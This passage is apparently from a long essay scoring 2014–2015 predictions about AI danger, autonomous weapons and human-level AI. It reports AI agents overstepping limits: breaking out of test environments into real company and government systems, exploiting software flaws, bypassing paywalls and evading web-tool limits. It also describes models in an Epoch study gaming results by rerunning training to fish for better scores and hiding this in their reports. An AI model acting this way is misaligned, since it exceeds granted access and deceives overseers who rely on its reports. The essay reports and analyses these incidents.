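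The summer's cases on government websites did little damage. In one, agents came across developer keys for a Department of Education service but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen. A few days later OpenAI delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

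Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four similar kinds of behaviour by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around barriers to data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the July incidents.

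By December 2026, general AI had broken out of test environments and into real companies without anyone intending it, but it had not caused anything like thousands of deaths. The catastrophe reading is still false two years after the deadline, but the capability reading now looks true, because a system that finds unknown flaws in software and uses them against a real company has much of what it would need to attack a hospital network or a power grid. OpenAI also suspected that its next model would reach the highest danger level it had defined.

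### Wrong or early?

Musk wrote "10 years at most", so a danger that arrived in the eleventh or twelfth year makes him wrong by his own terms. He missed by six months if the capability reading came true with the safeguards of May 2025, or by twenty months if it came true only with the break-ins of July 2026. Either is a small error for a forecast of 120 months. A town council warned in 2014 that a dam was likely to become unsafe within ten years would not feel misled if that happened in the twelfth.

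Musk's case is also better than the dates suggest, because some of what he described has happened. He questioned whether the leading companies could stop bad systems "from escaping into the Internet", and in 2026 their barriers failed several times. But staff could still switch the models off, and as far as the companies have disclosed, the models reached the internet from their makers' computers and did not copy themselves to machines elsewhere.

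There are good reasons not to give Musk much credit for the date. His five-year figure was badly wrong, since the most worrying general system in 2019 was one that wrote plausible paragraphs. His evidence was the pace of progress at companies such as DeepMind, whose programs were learning to play Atari games in 2014. The systems that became dangerous descend from the transformer, a design for processing language that Google researchers published only in 2017, and he could not have foreseen it from progress on games. He may have guessed a roughly right date from evidence that did not support it.

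Musk has also moved the date. A later commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Musk had begun saying he would be surprised if human-level AI did not exist by 2029, and found this less convincing after his first prediction. If a danger is real, someone who keeps predicting it five or ten years ahead will eventually be about right.

The sceptics did better on timing. In 2014, a participant with an AI background in the same discussion wrote that the remaining hurdles were "not 5-10 year hurdles" and that nothing from DeepMind would "escape onto the internet" any time soon. That held through both deadlines. The first serious escapes from testing came from other companies, eleven years and eight months after Musk's email. But the sceptic seems to have expected a much longer wait, so Musk may have given people a more useful idea of when to prepare. On balance, the ten-year claim was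 too early on the capability reading and wrong on the other two.

### What ten years without a catastrophe prove

Suppose two forecasters both accepted Musk's sentence in November 2014, but one took it to mean a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and the other took it to mean 5%. A listener who can't tell which of them understands AI better gives each an even chance of being right. Ten years pass without a catastrophe.

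The first forecaster had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 95%. Bayes' rule tells the listener to multiply the starting confidence in each forecaster by the chance that forecaster gave to what happened, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. The listener's confidence in the first forecaster becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 0.34.

The listener's confidence in the first forecaster falls from 50% to about 34%, which weakens the forecast but is far from refuting it. If that forecaster had meant 95%, confidence would have fallen to 5% against the same rival. The passing of the first deadline, in November 2019, was even weaker evidence. If each forecaster had spread the risk evenly over the decade, the listener would still have had about 42% confidence in the first forecaster at that point.

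The listener's own estimate of the danger changes even less. It was 27.5% before the decade began, halfway between the two forecasts, and would now be about 21% if the same forecasts applied to the next ten years. They probably do not apply, because AI could do far more in 2024 than in 2014, and a quiet decade with weaker systems is weak evidence about the next one.

The catastrophe reading includes disasters that kill thousands of people and leave billions alive to notice. This weakens a familiar objection to counting years without a catastrophe, which is that nobody could observe human extinction after it happened, so anyone alive to check would always find that it hadn't.

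Some other evidence favours the first forecaster. Suppose that break-ins like those of 2026 are twice as likely if the 50% forecast is right as they are if the 5% forecast is right. The factor of two is only a guess, but it would bring the listener's confidence in the first forecaster back up to about 51%, cancelling the effect of the ten quiet years.

### Verdicts at each deadline

The table uses OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and leaves out narrow AI, as Musk did.

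| Reading | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | November 2019 | False | The known deaths involved narrow systems such as Uber's test car |
| Catastrophe | November 2024 | False | Lawsuits alleged that chatbots contributed to individual deaths, far below the threshold |
| Capability | November 2019 | False | GPT-2 could produce propaganda and spam, with little sign of actual misuse |
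| Capability | November 2024 | Probably false, but early | Models gave experts some help with biological threats and were weak at cyberattacks and acting alone; companies applied stronger safeguards from May 2025, and models broke into real companies in 2026 |
| Arrival | November 2019 | False | The most general systems had only rudimentary skills outside writing text |
| Arrival | November 2024 | False | The best models failed at most long tasks and nearly all very hard mathematics |

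## What dates did Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates imply, and how do they stand now?

Hawking and Gates both allowed far more time than Musk's ten years, but neither named a year. Readers have to infer the dates from phrases such as "a few decades after that", and Hawking's most famous sentence contains no date.

### Hawking's hundred years

In May 2014 Hawking, writing with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, ordered the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. Autonomous weapons came first, because armies were already considering them. In the medium term, AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". Machines that people could not control came last, and the four scientists did not say how far off they were.

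The article mentions a span of years only in an analogy. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just tell them to call when they got here, but the scientists thought the world was treating AI in roughly that way. This is weak evidence that they expected superhuman AI in a few decades, between about 2034 and 2044, because the analogy would work as well with any delay long enough to prepare in.

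Hawking's best-known warning, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", comes from a BBC interview in December 2014 and gives no date. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* also quotes his next sentence, which begins "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", so what follows depends on an event he did not date either. The only forecast in the BBC report came from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed with Hawking. Carpenter thought full AI would come in the next few decades and was betting that it would be a good thing.

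Hawking finally gave a period in May 2015, at the Zeitgeist conference in London. According to CIO's *Stephen Hawking warns computers will overtake humans within 100 years*, he said computers would overtake humans "within the next 100 years" and that people would then need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with their own. That period ends in May 2115, and the claim would be true if computers overtook humans at any time before then.

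Computers had not overtaken humans in general by December 2026, though they were ahead in some fields. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This hardly counts against Hawking, because someone who spread the chance of computers overtaking humans evenly over his hundred years would have given it only about a 12% chance of happening in the first eleven and a half years.

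He later added a condition when he wrote, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of the book published after his death in 2018, that computers were likely to overtake humans within a hundred years if they continued to obey Moore's law. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore had observed that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Hawking took the law to mean that speed and memory double every eighteen months. At that rate, they would double about 67 times in a century, making computers roughly a hundred billion billion times as powerful.

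The condition makes the claim even harder to refute, since Hawking would not be wrong in 2115 if Moore's law had failed by then. It is also as poor a guide to the date as Musk's "close to exponential", because nobody knew how much computing power human-level intelligence needs. On Hawking's figures, computers should have become about 200 times as powerful between May 2015 and December 2026. Faster chips explain only part of AI's progress, however. Researchers also found better designs, such as the transformer, and companies ran many thousands of chips together.

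In October 2015 a Reddit user asked Hawking whether he was warning about current breakthroughs or about something that would "inevitably come in the distant future". He answered, "The latter," and told readers not to trust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would or would not come in their lifetime. His own hundred-year forecast was consistent with this advice, because few of his readers could expect to live until 2115.

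Hawking still thought the matter was urgent because, according to Tegmark's copy of his answers, learning how to make AI beneficial might take decades. If that research takes thirty years, it has to start within ten years to be ready for human-level AI forty years from now, and it is already ten years late if human-level AI is only twenty years away. This argument holds up well and doesn't require a confident forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

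The word "distant" has not held up as well. It was the questioner's word, and Hawking had told John Oliver the year before that the danger lay in the "not-too-distant future", but he accepted it. Eleven years later, companies were pausing the training of models because they feared what the models could do.

### Has AI taken off on its own?

Hawking's description of the event is easier to compare with the present than his dates are. He told the BBC that AI would "take off on its own", redesigning itself faster and faster. On Reddit he said that AI would first have to become better than humans at designing AI, so that it could improve itself without their help.

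AI already does much of the work. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote in May that AI systems could automate a major component of AI research and development. They write code, and increasingly they also write the tests and check the results, which speeds up the people who work with them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which gives him a close view and also an interest in the subject. He supported the claim with METR's measurements of the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need:

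| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The last figure is 1,440 times the first, so the length doubled every four or five months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

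But finishing a task that someone else has defined is only part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can run a whole project, from the first idea to the result. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their gains with those of SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

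Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, apparently by copying older methods. It also made training much slower. When Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that they could report scores that were higher by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

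The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one, so knowing the answer helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". Their evidence is thin, because it comes from the rediscovery of a single method, and the newest models could not be tested fairly. But other work supports their conclusion. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but two case studies suggest they can't yet handle open-ended questions. In both studies, the agents did all the engineering without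 help, but the researchers whose questions they worked on rejected the results.

Hawking's picture depends heavily on how much of AI research people still do. Suppose AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. Research would go five times faster, and better machines could not speed it up further until they took over some of the remaining fifth. Misleading write-ups increase the human share because somebody has to check every result.

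By December 2026, AI was helping people improve AI at a growing rate, but it was not doing so on its own, so it had not yet reached the point Hawking warned about. That point may not be far off, since Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast and think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Gates's two stages

Gates gave his timetable on Reddit on 28 January 2015, when someone asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. In his full answer, quoted in Cosmos' *Bill Gates concerned about artificial intelligence*, he said machines would first "do a lot of jobs for us and not be super intelligent", which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern.

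The date this implies depends on when the first stage begins and how long "a few decades" is. The phrase can hardly mean fewer than two, and many people would say three. The table counts from the start of the first stage. If Gates meant the decades to begin only when the machines had finished taking over those jobs, every date would be later.

| Start of the first stage | Reason for choosing it | Concern after two decades | Concern after three decades |
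|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | The month of the answer, as if the stage had already begun | 2035 | 2045 |
| January 2025 | Gates expected computers to be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years | 2045 | 2055 |
| 2030 | Gates now expects robots to start competing for some physical work by about then | 2050 | 2060 |

The first row is too generous, because Gates put the first stage in the future. The second row fits his words best. In the same session, he said people would use robots "very extensively" once robots could see and move easily, and he expected robots to master tasks such as picking fruit and moving a hospital patient. His ten-year forecast for software was good, but the table includes the third row because the robots are late.

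Gates's answer implies a date of 2035 at the earliest, more than ten years after Musk's last deadline. Yet in the next sentence Gates wrote that he agreed with Musk "and some others on this". He presumably agreed that superintelligence would be dangerous and that people should already be worried. He can't have meant Musk's date, which he may not have known. Newspapers that listed the two men together were right that both were worried, but a reader who thought Gates supported Musk's estimate of five to ten years would have been badly misled.

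Gates and Hawking also had somewhat different worries. Hawking's BBC warning was about machines that nobody controls. In March 2016, another Reddit user asked Gates whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. According to Hutt, in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Gates replied that he shared their view that it was dangerous for "a few people" to control a platform with extreme intelligence.

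### Jobs first, danger later?

Gates was roughly right about the order of events, but the gap between the two stages was much shorter than the few decades he expected. Machines started doing useful work before they became dangerous, and without being superintelligent. In September 2026, Gates told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed "the cyber threshold" and "the bio threshold" early that year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). If the first stage began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the gap was just over three years.

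The first stage had barely affected employment by then. Gates said in the same interview that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. In an essay of August 2026, published in shortened form as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he wrote that AI was hitting white-collar jobs only "modestly". Employment had fallen significantly among young workers in the jobs AI can most easily do, but not among their older colleagues. Machines were still far from doing "a lot of jobs for us", at least if a job means everything an employee does. One reason, suggested by Hong's result at Epoch, is that even the best models fall short of a good employee.

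Part of the reason danger would arrive before mass replacement is that attackers can use much less reliable AI than employers can. In the extracts in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), Gates expects the biggest change for workers to come when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because companies can then stop supervising it. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step job right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time, so a company would not trust it to work alone. But a hacking program that fails 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of getting in at least once in twenty independent attempts, which is good enough for a criminal.

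Gates did not allow for this in 2015. He seems to have thought danger would come with much greater intelligence, after machines had mastered ordinary work.

Gates's timetable can be defended. The Reddit user had asked about superintelligence, whereas the dangers Gates described in 2026 come from people misusing AI that is well short of it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reports that Gates himself regards misuse as the imminent risk and loss of control as a longer-term one, and that he does not think AI can yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. On this view, the concern he had in mind in 2015 might still be years away.

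The defence doesn't quite work, because Gates said only that the intelligence would be strong enough "to be a concern", not that it would have escaped. In August 2026 he included control of AI among the risks that were "flashing either yellow or red" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). By his own account, the concern arrived about nine years before the earliest date his answer allows. Musk's ten-year limit was closer, missing by less than two years on the capability reading.

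### How Gates changed his mind

Gates stayed fairly calm for years after 2015. In March 2023, according to Willison in *The Age of AI has begun*, he called the language models behind ChatGPT the most important advance since the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons. That July he wrote that the risks were "real but manageable". Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quoted him as adding that things were "not as grim as some people think". PC Gamer reported that he said on the podcast *Leading* that the issue was ill-intentioned people with powerful AI, not AI "getting out of control".

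Gates also began to describe superintelligence as close. He told the Harvard professor Arthur Brooks that AI's ability to be "arbitrarily smarter than humans" was only years away, according to TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution*. This was a large revision of his 2015 answer, but he did not yet sound alarmed.

Gates's tone changed during 2026. In January he wrote in his annual letter, "Optimism with Footnotes", that AI was starting to affect the job market and that the effect would grow over the next five years (Fortune, 2026; Pringle, 2026). By August he was telling Fried that the current course carried "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" and that the bad effects, except those of robots, were imminent.

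In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates gave two reasons for speaking out. One was that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations. He named three advances that had shocked him: the graphical user interface, which he came across in 1980; the system that became ChatGPT, which OpenAI's leaders showed him in 2022; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he examined closely in 2026. He found that Claude Code was "in a meaningful sense" better than he was at programming, the subject he knows best.

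The other reason was that he thought AI companies were now passing their own warning signs without saying so. He told GeekWire that people in the field had for years named developments that would make them stop and think. These included AI making bioweapons or cyberattacks easier, people becoming emotionally dependent on machines, large job losses, and the loss of control over the technology.

Gates has good evidence for his new dates on cyberattacks, but his claim about biology goes further than the public evidence. He pointed to models that find flaws in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years, and the break-ins of July 2026 showed that models could use such flaws against real companies. On biology, he told Klein that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, but Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their biological safeguards in 2025 only as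 a precaution. Gates has studied epidemics for a long time, and he warned in a 2015 talk that the world was not ready for one. That gives him relevant knowledge, but it may also make him quick to see this danger.

Gates deserves credit for revising his view openly and saying what changed it. He had expected the danger to come decades after machines took over many jobs. Despite a life spent in software and early access to OpenAI's work, he was still surprised by a programming tool in 2026. The size of his revision is a reason for caution, because his current timeline could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

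In August, Gates wrote that AI models would soon be substantially better than humans at "many" tasks. In December, his *My open letter to Congress about AI* changed "many" to "most". He did not say how soon, but he told an audience in San Francisco on 3 December that comparing AI with railways, personal computers and the internet was misleading, according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* (2026). If Gates is right and "soon" means the next few years, Hawking's claim that computers would overtake humans will come true more than eighty years before his deadline.

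## Were autonomous weapons "years, not decades" away in 2015?

On 28 July 2015, six months after the open letter on AI research, the Future of Life Institute released a second letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It made another dated claim, about autonomous weapons, and Musk, Hawking and Wozniak all signed it. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015).

The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", in the text The Conversation reprinted. Their example was an armed quadcopter drone that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets. They wrote that deploying autonomous weapons was feasible "practically if not legally" within "years, not decades". Gizmodo wrote that the capability was "a few years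 or decades away", which is too wide a range to check in any useful way.

The signatories also predicted an arms race. They thought that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would almost certainly follow, and the weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a phrase quoted in Madan's *Scientists warn of impending robot wars*. Small armed drones, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare and expensive materials, so the signatories expected warlords and terrorists to get them too. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's page, the signatories end by calling a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and asking for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts defensive weapons such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

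A day after the release, Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the signatories. Fourteen signatories were current or former presidents of professional bodies in the field. Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015) also lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the company Musk had named in his email, as a signatory. The Future of Life Institute later counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers.

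### Why this claim is easier to check

Musk never said what "something seriously dangerous" was, but the weapons letter named a technology and defined it. Its claim was about feasibility, so one working weapon would be enough to prove the signatories right, whereas a forecast of a risk is consistent with almost any outcome. A lack of weapons in use would not prove the signatories wrong, since armies might have had the weapon and kept it in storage for legal reasons. This is presumably why they added "practically if not legally".

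They were also better placed than Musk to judge. Few of them made weapons, but many worked on the image recognition and navigation that such weapons need. However, they were campaigning for a ban, which gave them a reason to make the danger sound close.

Some weapons already met this definition in 2015. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it, without anyone approving the individual target. If the Harpy counts, autonomous weapons weren't years away. The signatories evidently had in mind a machine that finds and attacks people, which is harder to build.

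### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first serious candidate appeared within five years. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on the 2020 fighting in Libya, when Turkish-backed forces drove the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that blows itself up on its target, so it is close to the letter's example. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

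The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although many newspapers took its account to describe the first time a machine had decided to kill a person. It described what the weapons were programmed to do, not what one of them did in a particular attack. It also wrote that the convoys were "remotely engaged", which suggests an operator. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. Wreckage can't settle the dispute, because it looks the same whether the drone or an operator chose the target. Libya is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous attack took place, and only slightly better evidence that one was possible.

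### Who chooses the target in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, but much of it concerns drones that don't choose their own targets. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both sides use AI-powered drones. In most cases the AI helps with the last stretch of the flight. A pilot steers a small drone using live video from its camera, and the enemy tries to jam the radio link. So the pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers into it. This is a large military advantage, but the drone is not autonomous in the letter's sense, because a person chose the target.

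The distinction is less clear when software also finds the target. A Ukrainian quoted in Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda was delighted that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who approves whatever the software has found still decides on each attack, but may know very little about the target.

Swarms are harder to classify. According to The Decoder, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, Ukraine routinely sends out groups of drones after an operator has marked the area to attack. In a typical mission, one drone maps a route to a Russian position and two others follow with explosives, deciding between themselves which will strike and when. An operator who marks an area containing one trench has in effect chosen the target, but one who marks an area containing a village has left that choice to the drones.

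The best candidate for a fully autonomous attack is a test that reportedly took place in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes ten quadcopters that flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in the same journal, adds that the drones cut their own communications link, and attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. A developer has a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do, and drones without a link may leave no video or operator's log to check.

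Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. The rule is presumably about the decision to attack, since Ukrainian forces already use AI guidance in that stage.

Other evidence suggests that such attacks are rare, if they happen at all. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that AI systems in Ukraine typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine announced in 2026 that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, but The Decoder pointed out that unmanned operations are not necessarily autonomous, and that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation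 in December 2024.

| Case | What a person decides | What the software decides | Autonomous by the letter's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Target and route | Neither | No |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Target | How to reach it once the link breaks | No |
| Ukrainian swarms | Area to attack | Which drone strikes, and when | Only if the area holds several possible targets |
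| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | Unproved |
| Ten quadcopters, Ukraine, 2024 | Where to send them | Whom to attack | Yes, if the developer's account is true |

News reports often fail to distinguish clearly between autonomous weapons and other drones. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) begins with autonomous weapons, then discusses drone strikes in Sudan that killed at least 19 people in one weekend, ten of them children. Nothing in the article indicates that those drones chose their own targets.

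### Scoring the claim

"Years, not decades" most naturally means less than ten years, which puts the deadline in July 2025. A generous reader could allow anything under twenty years, which would move the deadline to July 2035.

The signatories were right that autonomous weapons would become feasible, and this probably happened within the shorter period. By 2024, drones in Ukraine could recognise a target, track it and steer into it without a radio link. To make them autonomous, an engineer mainly had to remove the need for human approval. This conclusion does not depend on Kokhanovskyy's account, although a confirmed test in mid-2024 would settle the question, since it would have taken place about a year before the shorter period ended.

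The claim is much less secure if the weapon has to work well. A drone that attacks everything it meets is the easiest kind to build. The signatories' example was a drone that attacks only people who meet certain criteria, and no public evidence shows that a drone can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, or from a soldier who is surrendering. A claim that armies would be using such weapons against people would also still be unproved. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Irish Times, 2026), so they did not think this was already happening. Days later, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that countries were already using weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Both can be right, because a weapon such as the Harpy selects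 radars, not people.

The prediction of an arms race has largely come true. In the same joint statement, quoted by PBS, the UN and the Red Cross wrote that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Ukraine's president, Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis. But autonomous weapons are not yet as widely available as Kalashnikovs. Deen reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still warning in November 2026 that they could soon become widely accessible.

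### Would a ban work, and would it save lives?

Critics of the letter had two main objections in 2015, and neither was about the date. The technology journalist Evan Ackerman argued in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that no ban would stop people from building armed robots, because the parts were too cheap and easy to get. The signatories had anticipated this by pointing to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. Such treaties can be useful without being perfect: Syria used sarin after joining the chemical weapons treaty, but most armies that once held large stocks of chemical weapons have destroyed them.

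The comparison has weaknesses, though. Inspectors can look for a nerve gas factory, but the difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be a software update. Armies gave up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to want drones that need no radio link. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, published in Small Wars Journal, argues that the United States should push for common standards of testing and accountability rather than focus on a total ban, which adversaries might ignore.

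These difficulties also support acting early, since it is harder to take a weapon away from armies that have come to rely on it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned for a ban, recalled in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell took ten years after Hiroshima to issue their appeal about nuclear weapons. Asaro wanted an agreement before autonomous weapons threatened global security.

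The other objection was that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for years that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to protect itself. The signatories replied in the letter that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier to go to war, so there might be more wars even if each killed fewer people. A legal reply is that the laws of war require someone to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a machine gets this wrong.

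Arkin's argument is about what autonomous weapons could become, and nobody has shown that they can't. But the only reported test in Ukraine doesn't support it, since the drones were set to destroy whatever they found. Armies may well use weapons like these long before anyone builds ones that choose targets carefully.

### Where the treaty talks stand

No treaty restricts autonomous weapons as such, more than eleven years after the letter. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement through which states banned blinding lasers in 1995. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Japan, the United States and others blocked one in 2021, at a review conference that followed eight years of work, according to The Japan Times (2021). In 2023 the UN and the Red Cross asked governments to conclude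 a treaty by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Governments came a little closer to an agreement in September 2026, when a group of their experts settled on possible elements for it. The experts left open what kind of agreement it would be, according to a United Nations transcript. The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak.

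*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates cut back the proposed text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

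Under the final text, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. More states will support a text that commits them to less. A non-binding UN General Assembly resolution had the support of 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

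The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, but Tegmark, whose institute had organised the 2015 letter, called it "an empty agreement". If the next two years of talks also fail, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for cluster bombs in talks that began in Oslo in 2007 and ended in 2008. No single country could veto such a treaty, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and neither has joined the one on cluster bombs.

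## When did AI researchers expect human-level AI, and how have their dates fared?

Many signers of the weapons letter were AI researchers writing about machines they could nearly build. Human-level AI was further off, and researchers disagreed widely about when it would come. The fullest record of their views from before the warnings is a survey that two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, ran in 2012 and 2013, so Musk's and Hawking's warnings can't have influenced the answers.

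### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it would put some researchers off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such AI would exist. They could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

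The questionnaire went to about 550 people in four groups. The most useful group for judging the warnings is the hundred most-cited living AI researchers. The table gives each group's medians, where a median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
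| Participants in AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The row for all respondents is less useful than it looks because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended AGI conferences, and they probably take the prospect more seriously than most researchers do. Their answers pull the overall year for a 50% chance down to 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers gave. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" out of the averages. Seven people answered "never" for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance.

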